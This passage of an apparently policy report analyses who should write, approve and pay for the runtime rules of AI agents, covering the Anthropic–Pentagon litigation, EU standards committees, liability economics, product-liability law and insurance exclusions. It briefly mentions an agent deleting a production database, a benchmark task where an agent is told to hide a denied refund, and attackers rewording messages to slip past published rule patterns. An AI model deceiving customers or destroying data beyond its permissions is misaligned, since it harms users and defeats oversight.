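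Two courts reached opposite results on two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California blocked one, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the judge found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk. The government had told the appeals court that the designations were separate actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

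Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

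Anthropic's two limits were terms in a contract, not runtime rules, but the dispute is relevant to who should write either kind. Anthropic lost a major customer over the limits, so wanting more sales doesn't explain them well, though they may have helped its reputation elsewhere. The limits would also have protected people who had no part in the contract.

Any operator might raise the department's objection. A vendor that can restrict what an agent does has power over the work the agent is used for, and no voter or customer chose the vendor to have that power. If statutes define the public interest, "any lawful use" serves it by definition. But legislators may never have considered a kind of surveillance that used to require thousands of analysts, so the lack of a law against it is weak evidence that the public would accept it.

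### Operators and their own customers

Operators can write rules that protect the firm from people with a legitimate claim. US law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to offer a simple way to cancel. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Vonage, an internet phone company, let customers sign up online but made them call a "retention" employee to cancel. In November 2022 Vonage agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case. The phone requirement appears to go against the public interest expressed in the law, but because Vonage settled, no court decided whether it had made cancelling difficult on purpose.

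Vonage's rule applied to human staff, and for AI agents the argument is still largely theoretical. The closest example in the research on agents is an invented one, the benchmark task in which an operator tells its agent to hide that a refund was denied.

A shop that writes its refund agent's rules could harm honest customers without meaning to. Suppose a new rule blocks 100 refund requests for $60 each, 20 of them fraudulent and 80 legitimate. The shop keeps $6,000, but unless somebody investigates the refusals, its accounts won't show that it owed $4,800 of this to honest customers. An agent that assigns shifts or approves sick leave could harm workers in the same way, and they can't change employers as easily as shoppers change shops.

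### Who sits on the European committee

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the AI Act's harmonised standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, and don't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others from posts and conference pages. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) gives the results for the 143 people the group found.

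| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 55% of the 143 members whose employers were identified, but the European Commission says the committee has more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the true share could be from 39% to 68%, depending on whom the other 57 work for. Consultants may also be easier to identify through LinkedIn, where many of them look for clients.

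A questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 suggests the opposite. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply doesn't include a response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The two counts could be compatible if self-employed consultants described themselves as independent.

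The Commission also defends the companies' presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. Corporate Europe Observatory wants conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, but the Commission replies that these would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason to let companies' engineers take part, but not to keep the public from knowing who employs them.

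Head counts also leave out much of what determines influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, which cast the votes. One unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. However, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management.

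The best evidence on capture is a dispute about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it, and an unnamed committee member said that large technology companies pushed to use it for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the standard deals with risks to the organisation. Using it would therefore have departed from the public interest as the Act defines it.

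The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. This looks like a failed attempt at capture, though the evidence of intent comes mainly from anonymous interviews.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

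### Seats that come with fees

At the Agentic AI Foundation, companies can buy seats on the governing board more directly, by paying for the most expensive tier of membership. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, launched the foundation in December 2025 as a home for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The eight companies in that tier at the launch were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them sell agents or the platforms that agents run on, and none represents consumers or workers.

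The board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. A membership fee therefore doesn't buy a vote on the protocol's text, although some maintainers work for member companies. In Europe, companies pay a fee to each national body they join, but countries hold the votes. Four groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment receive EU money to take part, but they can't vote.

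### Regulators and unpublished criteria

Companies also offer regulators rules they have already written. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed for developers of the most capable models. The framework would write several state laws into federal law and stop states from adding their own. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a proposal like this is capture only if lawmakers adopt it and it serves OpenAI while harming the public. Copying the existing state laws probably wouldn't do that, but blocking stricter ones later might.

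A regulator can also serve the interests of whoever is in power. On June 2, 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then received approval for a broad release in July.

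The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries most that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

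The criteria are still secret. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, lists in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) what outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. A source familiar with that briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the reported conditions for coverage. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved.

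This may not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because their definition requires the industry to cause the departure, and here the government acted against one of the industry's largest companies. Outsiders also can't show a departure from criteria they can't read. The government has a reason to keep some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But it could still publish who decides, by what deadline, and how a company can appeal.

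The brokers subject to the Market Access Rule, by contrast, could read the rule before the SEC fined anyone for breaking it. If a regulator approved agents' runtime rules in private, a shop would not know whether its refund limit was acceptable until an official objected.

### What each remedy would fix

Publishing rules and logging changes lets outsiders see when a vendor departs from its earlier rules. Because Claude Code's lists are public, they could notice that Anthropic had loosened its rule on default branches. A log that gave the reason for each change would also help them judge intent. But attackers can read published attack patterns and reword their messages to avoid a match, so for a rule that relies on such a pattern, a vendor might publish the purpose, test results and history but not the pattern itself.

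The equivalent for a committee would be a public list of its members and their employers. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards. The court took no position on minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes.

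Balanced voting stops an interest group from winning by sending more people. Suppose a body that writes refund standards has 60 vendors, 30 shops and 10 consumer groups. If each member has one vote, the vendors have a majority. If each category has a third of the vote, the vendors need allies. NERC uses a more complex version of this system for the electric grid. Balanced voting works only if members disclose whom they represent, because otherwise a vendor could pay a consultant to vote as a shop.

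Grants help public-interest groups attend standards meetings. The four European groups share about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. One non-profit's expert needed nine months to get access to the committee's documents. More money would pay for more experts, but the groups still couldn't vote on the final text.

Independent testing can find a departure even if nobody intended it. A tester could send the shop's agent honest and fraudulent refund requests and publish how many of each it refused, which would reveal the $4,800 that the shop's accounts don't show. Someone other than the shop should choose the tester, unlike in AIUC-1, where applicants choose their auditor. Testing would not have resolved the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because they disagreed about what Claude should be allowed to do.

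## Who pays when a rule fails

An independent test could show that a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, but it would not repay a customer who lost $60. Who bears that loss depends on courts, contracts and insurers. The outcome also affects who writes the rules, because a company that has to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent it.

The simplest principle is that whoever wrote a rule should pay when it fails. This seems fair and rewards careful drafting, but it doesn't cover the many failures that happen because nobody wrote the rule that was needed. It would also reward vendors for writing as little as possible, because a vendor with no block rules would owe nothing, while one with 45 could be sued over any of them.

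### Who could have avoided the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply pay for it, even if they had no part in writing the rule that failed.

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same vendor's refund agent, which has no rule against paying a refund twice. Duplicate refunds cost each shop €1,000 a year, or €1 million in total. The vendor could write the rule once for €200,000. Each shop could write its own for €5,000, or €5 million in total.

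If the vendor bears the loss, it will spend €200,000 to write the rule and avoid paying €1 million a year, recovering the money in about ten weeks. When the loss falls on the shops instead, the vendor loses nothing by leaving the rule out, and each shop would need five years to recover the cost of writing it.

The shops might get the rule even if the vendor weren't liable for the loss. If the vendor raised its price by €200 per shop to pay for the rule, each shop would still be €800 better off after a year. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost will reach the cheapest outcome no matter who is legally liable. But a shop can't bargain for a rule unless it knows the rule is missing, so the vendor's liability matters most when customers can't judge what they are buying.

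Suppose the missing rule is a refund limit, and the right limit for each shop depends on facts only that shop knows. The vendor can still spend €200,000 to write a rule, but it has to choose one limit for everybody. Suppose that limit stops all the bad refunds but delays so many good ones that it costs each shop €1,500 a year in staff time and lost customers. A shop that spends €5,000 on its own rule avoids both the bad refunds and the cost of the delays.

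| Total cost over ten years | Rule against duplicate refunds | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes a rule | €10 million | €10 million |
| The vendor writes one for everybody | €0.2 million | €15.2 million |
| Each shop writes its own | €5 million | €5 million |

The rule against duplicates costs least if the vendor writes it, but the shops should write the limit because they can do so at a lower cost. Making the vendor liable for bad refunds would do harm in the case of the limit. If the vendor had to pay for bad refunds but not for delaying good ones, it would impose its own limit on every shop, saving €10 million but costing the shops €15 million.

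These figures exclude interest and maintenance, and they depend on the rule staying useful for ten years. If the shops replaced their agents after three years, they would have spent €5 million on the limit to prevent €3 million of losses. Losses also vary by shop, so one that loses €10,000 a year to bad refunds should write the rule, but one that loses €100 should not.

A court can hardly do this calculation for every shop. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier test, which puts the loss on the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party is the vendor for duplicate refunds, since it knows how its agent processes requests, and the shop for the refund limit.

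### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Liability prevents harm only if the people who could prevent the harm expect to pay for it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out two conditions under which liability works worse than regulation.

Liability can give a defendant too little reason to prevent harm when the defendant can't pay for all of it. Suppose the author of a free rule pack has €50,000 in savings, and a €100,000 test would prevent a failure that is otherwise certain to cost operators €1 million. The author can't lose more than €50,000 in court, so has no financial reason to spend €100,000 on the test. Adam Lin, who built Agent Threat Rules from savings, is financially closer to this author than to Microsoft.

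The victims may also never sue. If a shop's rule wrongly refuses honest customers, few will hire a lawyer over $60. Some may not even learn that a rule made the decision.

Shavell also gave two reasons to prefer liability. Firms often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, as the shop does about its refunds. Courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. He concluded that the best arrangement usually combines liability and regulation. For refund agents, that would suggest a legal duty to check every payment before it goes out, with liability giving firms a reason to choose a sensible limit.

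Regulators rarely pay for their mistakes. In the United States, for example, the federal government is generally immune from claims over policy choices that the law leaves to its agencies. If a regulator ordered every shop to use a $100 limit and the limit did more harm than good, the shops and their customers would bear the cost.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective software even without proof that they were careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a product substantially changed by an update counts as new, so an agent already on sale could later come under the 2024 directive.

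Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work.

| Failure | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The shop's agent pays $5,000 to a fraudster | No. The shop is a company, and it lost only money |
| An agent deletes a company's production database, as at PocketOS | No. The data were for professional use |
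| An agent deletes somebody's family photographs, and there is no backup | Yes, for any financial loss, if the agent was defective |
| An agent reveals a gift recipient's address, and a violent former partner injures her | Possibly, for the injury. The disclosure alone would not be enough |

In the last case, the attacker's crime would not reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the directive rules that out when a defect also contributed to the harm.

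This law matters to anyone who writes a commercial rule pack. When a product exists to prevent damage, a court has to consider any failure to do so. The directive's preamble uses a smoke alarm as an example, and a rule meant to block dangerous actions seems similar. But a missed attack does not automatically prove a defect. The test is how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and a product isn't defective merely because a better version appeared later. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

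Manufacturers remain responsible for the updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They are not responsible if the owner fails to install one. If an operator froze its rule pack in May and a rule released in June would have prevented an injury, the vendor would have a good defence.

A pack consisting only of text patterns is harder to classify, because the directive's preamble excludes information, and even bare source code, from the definition of a product. A court might treat a published list of attack phrases as information. But if a vendor builds the list into its security software, the list probably counts as a component, because the directive includes intangible items in its definition of a component.

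An operator becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Unless other product-safety law sets the threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

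Raising a refund limit from $50 to $100 in a field that the vendor provides would probably not meet this test, but rewriting the agent's software to bypass the enforcement point probably would. Deleting a vendor's block rule through an official setting falls in between. It may make the agent much more dangerous, but the vendor has allowed it and should have foreseen it, so the vendor may remain liable. An operator that avoids liability under the directive this way can still be sued for negligence under national law.

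The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, so a vendor that can't produce its logs is in a weak position. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, showing that a defect was likely can be enough.

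The directive also exempts a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with the law. Someone injured by a rule that a statute dictated exactly might therefore have no claim against the manufacturer and little chance against the state. Letting companies choose their own limits avoids this gap.

### An agent cannot take the blame

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

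The author of a rule pack could argue that an operator deleted the relevant rule, and the operator could reply that the rule would not have worked anyway. A record of who changed which rule, and when, would help a court decide between them. Neither could win by arguing that the agent made its own decision.

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

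The case came before a small-claims body, so other courts don't have to follow it, but its reasoning applies easily to a shop. The customer deals with the shop, and the shop is responsible for what its agent tells them, whether the shop wrote the agent's rules, edited them or bought them unread. If a vendor's rule was at fault, the shop would have to recover the money from the vendor under their contract.

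*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a software vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and alleges that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf, which could make it directly liable. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

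The 2024 ruling in Mobley v. Workday distinguished between software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria and software that takes part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. On that reasoning, a vendor that lets customers enter their own refund limit runs less risk than one whose classifier decides which customers seem dishonest. An employer that edits such a classifier's rules is also at risk, because discrimination law applies to employers regardless of whose software they use.

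### Delta against CrowdStrike

The best-known lawsuit over what a vendor owes for a bad update is still in its early stages. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, after CrowdStrike's faulty pattern file crashed millions of Windows computers that July. Delta put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta's disruption lasted as long as it did because its systems were outdated and it refused offers of help.

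On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed. These are the main claims.

| Delta's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence, because CrowdStrike released the file without adequate testing or a staged release | Proceeds |
| Computer trespass, because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates | Proceeds |
| Fraud | Mostly dismissed |
| Product liability | Withdrawn by Delta before the ruling |

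The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower fraud claim survived, over an alleged promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers.

The judge ruled that Delta had alleged enough to continue, but did not decide whether its allegations were true. That is still the latest ruling on Delta's claims. In its report for the quarter to April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) describes discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, as ongoing.

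Even if Delta wins, its contract may keep it from recovering most of its losses. The agreement it signed in June 2022 limits liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects any award to be in the "single-digit millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the losses Delta claims. The gross negligence claim matters partly because courts often refuse to enforce such limits when a company has been extremely careless.

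Delta also has to overcome the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a company from suing for negligence to recover purely financial losses that its contract already addresses. CRN reports that Delta's general arguments against applying the rule did not persuade the judge.

The passengers have done worse. They had no contract with CrowdStrike and sued for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because, as CrowdStrike (2025) explains, federal airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026. That law applies only to airlines, so the result doesn't show how a court would rule if a shop's agent harmed customers.

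The trespass claim may be the most useful warning for vendors of agent rules. If a vendor sends an emergency rule to a customer who has switched off automatic updates and the rule fails, the customer can argue that the vendor had no permission to install it, even if the vendor was trying to help.

### What the contract leaves the operator

CrowdStrike's terms are an example of what a company accepts when it buys protection from a vendor. The standard terms on CrowdStrike's website, which may differ from Delta's, exclude liability for lost profits, revenue and data. They also cap either side's liability at the fees for the product over the subscription term, with exceptions such as intellectual-property claims.

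Suppose the shop paid €3,000 for a year of rules on similar terms, and a bad update blocked all its refunds for a week. If the shop lost €50,000 in sales and spent €4,000 on repairs, it could recover at most €3,000 of the repair costs and none of the lost sales.

CrowdStrike's terms also warrant that the product will operate without errors, but they limit the remedy to a correction, a workaround or a refund of the unused subscription. The warranty doesn't apply if somebody other than CrowdStrike has modified the product, or if the fault comes from failing to use an update. CrowdStrike doesn't guarantee that it will find every threat. Under terms like these, an operator that edits a vendor's rule to suit its business could lose even the refund.

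Vendors have a reasonable argument for such limits. A vendor that charges €3,000 can't insure every customer against a loss of €50,000, let alone $500 million, without charging far more. A customer also knows better than the vendor what an interruption would cost, and can prepare for one. But the limits weaken Calabresi's incentive. In the example of duplicate refunds, a vendor that owed the shops €1 million a year would spend €200,000 to write the rule. If its contracts limited what it owed to €100 per shop, it would owe €100,000 and would save money in the first year by leaving the rule out.

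Free rule packs offer even less protection. Agent Threat Rules uses the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that provides the software without any warranty and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages. An operator may edit the rules freely, but if the rules miss an attack or block every refund, the licence gives the operator no claim against Lin. These terms are fair for volunteer work, since few people would publish free rules if doing so put their savings at risk.

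In the EU, no contract or licence can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the new directive. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which probably protects a volunteer who writes rules but not someone who sells them. A company that builds free rules into a commercial product is liable for their defects. When a small software company sells its rules to a larger manufacturer, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't recover its costs from the smaller company, but an injured person can still sue either.

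The way Microsoft handled Agent Threat Rules may also matter under the directive. A manufacturer doesn't consent to an outside component merely by making it technically possible to connect or by recommending it. Imran Siddique's decision to accept Lin's converter only as a community example, rather than as part of the core toolkit, might therefore have reduced Microsoft's responsibility for rules that operators convert themselves. Microsoft would find it harder to deny responsibility for the 287 rules it copied into the toolkit, although it is unclear whether giving the toolkit away counts as commercial supply.

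### What following a standard is worth in court

Operators often hope that a certificate will protect them if something goes wrong. Ohio has offered a version of this protection since November 2018. A business sued by an individual over a data breach has a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a named framework. These frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, its SP 800-53 catalogue and the CIS Controls. PCI DSS counts only alongside another named framework. When a framework changes, the business generally has a year to conform to the new version.

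The defence covers claims that poor security caused a breach that threatens identity theft or fraud, but not claims for breaking a contract. The shop might be able to rely on it if hackers used its agent to steal card numbers. The defence probably wouldn't apply if the agent wrongly refused a refund or gave a gift recipient's address to a violent former partner.

Without such a statute, following industry custom doesn't guarantee protection from liability. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led a careful captain to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that tugs did not generally carry receivers.

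In 1932 Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Receivers were cheap and reliable, so the owner was liable for failing to supply them.

A shop that puts its refund limit only in the agent's prompt could lose for the same reason, even if every other shop does it. Enforcement points are available, some of them free, and in Millstone and colleagues' tests an enforced boundary prevented nearly all the failures that rules in a prompt did not. The shop could reply that the boundary also reduced the number of completed tasks, a drawback the radio receiver did not have.

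American courts generally treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of care but not as proof, because the standards are written versions of industry custom. In Europe, following harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the liability directive doesn't exempt a product merely because it follows a voluntary standard.

Safe harbours give firms a reason to adopt controls before an accident, because a small shop can't predict what a judge will consider reasonable but can follow a list of controls. But the protection can continue after the list stops being useful, or cover harms the list omits. If a legislature gave full protection to operators certified under AIUC-1, which lets them choose their own transaction limits, a shop with an enforced limit of $1 million could have a complete defence, and its victims would bear the losses that the weak standard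 allowed. A safer law would protect an operator only if the standard had a control for the kind of harm that occurred and the control was working at the time.

Writing a standard can create liability. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks liable to William Snyder, who had contracted HIV from a transfusion. The association's standards had not required an available test that could have identified risky donors. The court reasoned that blood banks relied heavily on the association and that the association had invited them to. In other cases, courts have refused to hold standard-setters liable, partly because standard-setters do not control whether members follow the standard. An association that wrote refund rules for AI agents and certified compliance would look more like the blood banks' association than one that only published advice.

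### What insurers exclude

An operator that can't recover its loss from a vendor may turn to its insurer, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes a company's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. A general liability policy would rarely cover a $5,000 refund to a fraudster anyway. It might cover the gift recipient's injury, but the exclusion could remove that cover.

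The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, to be added to insurance policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It also excludes claims that a company had inadequate policies or procedures for AI. An operator with that clause would have no cover for the consequences of writing bad rules or failing to write any. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply them at that time.

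Shared rules help to explain insurers' caution. A vendor may be the cheapest source of a rule and still make its customers harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a rule failure that costs €50,000. If every shop writes its own rules and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €500,000, and will see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the shops use the same vendor's rules and the rules fail for everyone at once, the average cost is still €500,000 a year, but the insurer will pay €50 million in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the others.

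Other insurers cover AI under certain conditions. AIUC ties its policies to the tests required by AIUC-1. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a support agent's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy might cover a resulting loss. If the agent had been 85% accurate from the start, the operator would bear the losses from its ordinary mistakes, because its performance would not have declined.

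Having insurance doesn't guarantee payment. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for business lost in the CrowdStrike outage. Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, reports that the insurer has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, because it believes United is seeking to recover the same loss twice. The dispute is over the terms of ordinary cyber cover, not an AI exclusion.

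Insurers can also refuse to pay if a customer misdescribed its controls. In 2022, Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had reported using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) to protect its servers, but Travelers alleged that it protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An operator could make the same mistake by telling its insurer that an enforced limit applies to every refund when some refunds bypass it.

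## Dividing one rule set among several authors

When 1,000 shops use the same refund agent, the vendor can write the rule against duplicate refunds with the least effort, but each shop should set its own refund limit. Both rules can run at the same enforcement point, so the four authors don't have to compete for the whole rule set. Governments already divide security and safety rules in several ways, and some of those ways would suit agents.

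### Leaving blanks for the operator

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53, contains many controls with marked blanks for an organisation to fill in. The control on failed logins, reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation's *AC-7*, begins "Enforce a limit of [Assignment: organization-defined number] consecutive invalid logon attempts". The organisation also sets the period over which it counts the attempts and chooses what happens at the limit, such as locking the account for a set time, locking it until an administrator releases it, or delaying the next attempt.

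NIST decides that there must be a limit, and the organisation sets it. An overlay, such as those NIST plans for agents, can set the limit for a whole group of organisations.

A retailers' association could write a similar control for agents: "Hold any refund above [amount] until [role] approves it." A shop could then fill in $100 and its finance manager. To stop a shop from entering $1 million, the association could cap the amount, for instance at twice the shop's average order.

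A blank also needs a safe default. Anthropic's classifier treats a customer's internal domains as untrusted until the customer names them, and an empty refund limit should likewise mean that every refund requires approval.

### One party drafts and another approves

The US military lets vendors draft the security settings for their own products. A Security Technical Implementation Guide (STIG) lists these settings and explains how to check them. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes the guides, but vendors usually write them because they know their products best, according to MITRE's *Security Technical Implementation Guides*. DISA first let vendors do this for mobile devices. Sherald, whose team created the process, recalls in DVIDS's *DISA Team Develops New STIG Process* that a device could be "literally off the market" before DISA had made it secure enough for military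 networks.

DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025) describes the current procedure:

1. The vendor applies, and DISA decides whether the military needs a guide for the product.
2. DISA supplies a template of requirements for that type of product, each linked to a control in SP 800-53.
3. For each requirement, the vendor states whether customers can configure the product to meet it, the product always meets it, the product cannot meet it, or the requirement does not apply. If customers have to change a setting, the vendor writes instructions for checking and correcting it.
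4. DISA reviews the draft, which it can reject, and tests the instructions on the product.
5. A senior DISA official approves the guide and may restrict where the military uses the product.

DISA wrote the template, so the vendor can't omit an inconvenient requirement. For refund agents, a regulator could supply the template, and AWS or Microsoft could write the instructions for its own gateway. Regulators also approve industry's drafts for the electric grid, but those drafts contain the requirements themselves.

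DISA publishes only the requirements that customers can meet by changing a setting. Military officials can request the list of requirements the product cannot meet, but DISA withholds it from the public to protect the vendor's proprietary information. A shop choosing a refund agent would need that list most.

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that the government compel each company to write rules for its own business. An agency would invite comments from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax. The company would pay for inspectors, and it would be a crime for their director not to report that management had overruled them. The government could punish a company for breaking its approved rules.

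Braithwaite, a criminologist who with a colleague had interviewed more than 200 senior executives, thought companies could inspect themselves more thoroughly than governments could. At one Australian drug plant, the parent company sent inspectors twice a year, usually three at a time. They arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

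A company that can inspect itself well may still write rules that let it evade the purpose of the law. Braithwaite conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this objection, but suspected that simple rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated rules for all companies. He also wanted some limits to be national and non-negotiable, such as the amount of dust allowed in a coal mine. A requirement that shops refund the card used for the purchase could have the same status.

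Approving every company's rules would take a lot of staff. If 100,000 shops submitted rules for their agents and each review took two hours, the agency would need about 110 officials for a year, and it would have to review rules again as shops changed their limits. The agency could avoid most of this work by approving one template and reviewing only the shops that departed from it.

### Licensed private regulators

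Governments could also pass the work to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies that build or use AI would have to hire one of these regulators. They could choose which one, but unlike under self-regulation, they could not choose the outcomes.

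For refund agents, a government might set a target of at most one wrongful refund in 10,000. A private regulator that specialised in retail could write rules to meet this target and revise them every week. But some shops would look for the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to measure the results and withdraw licences from regulators that missed the target. Measuring the results would be difficult because wrongful refunds are hard to count. Hadfield and Clark concede in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

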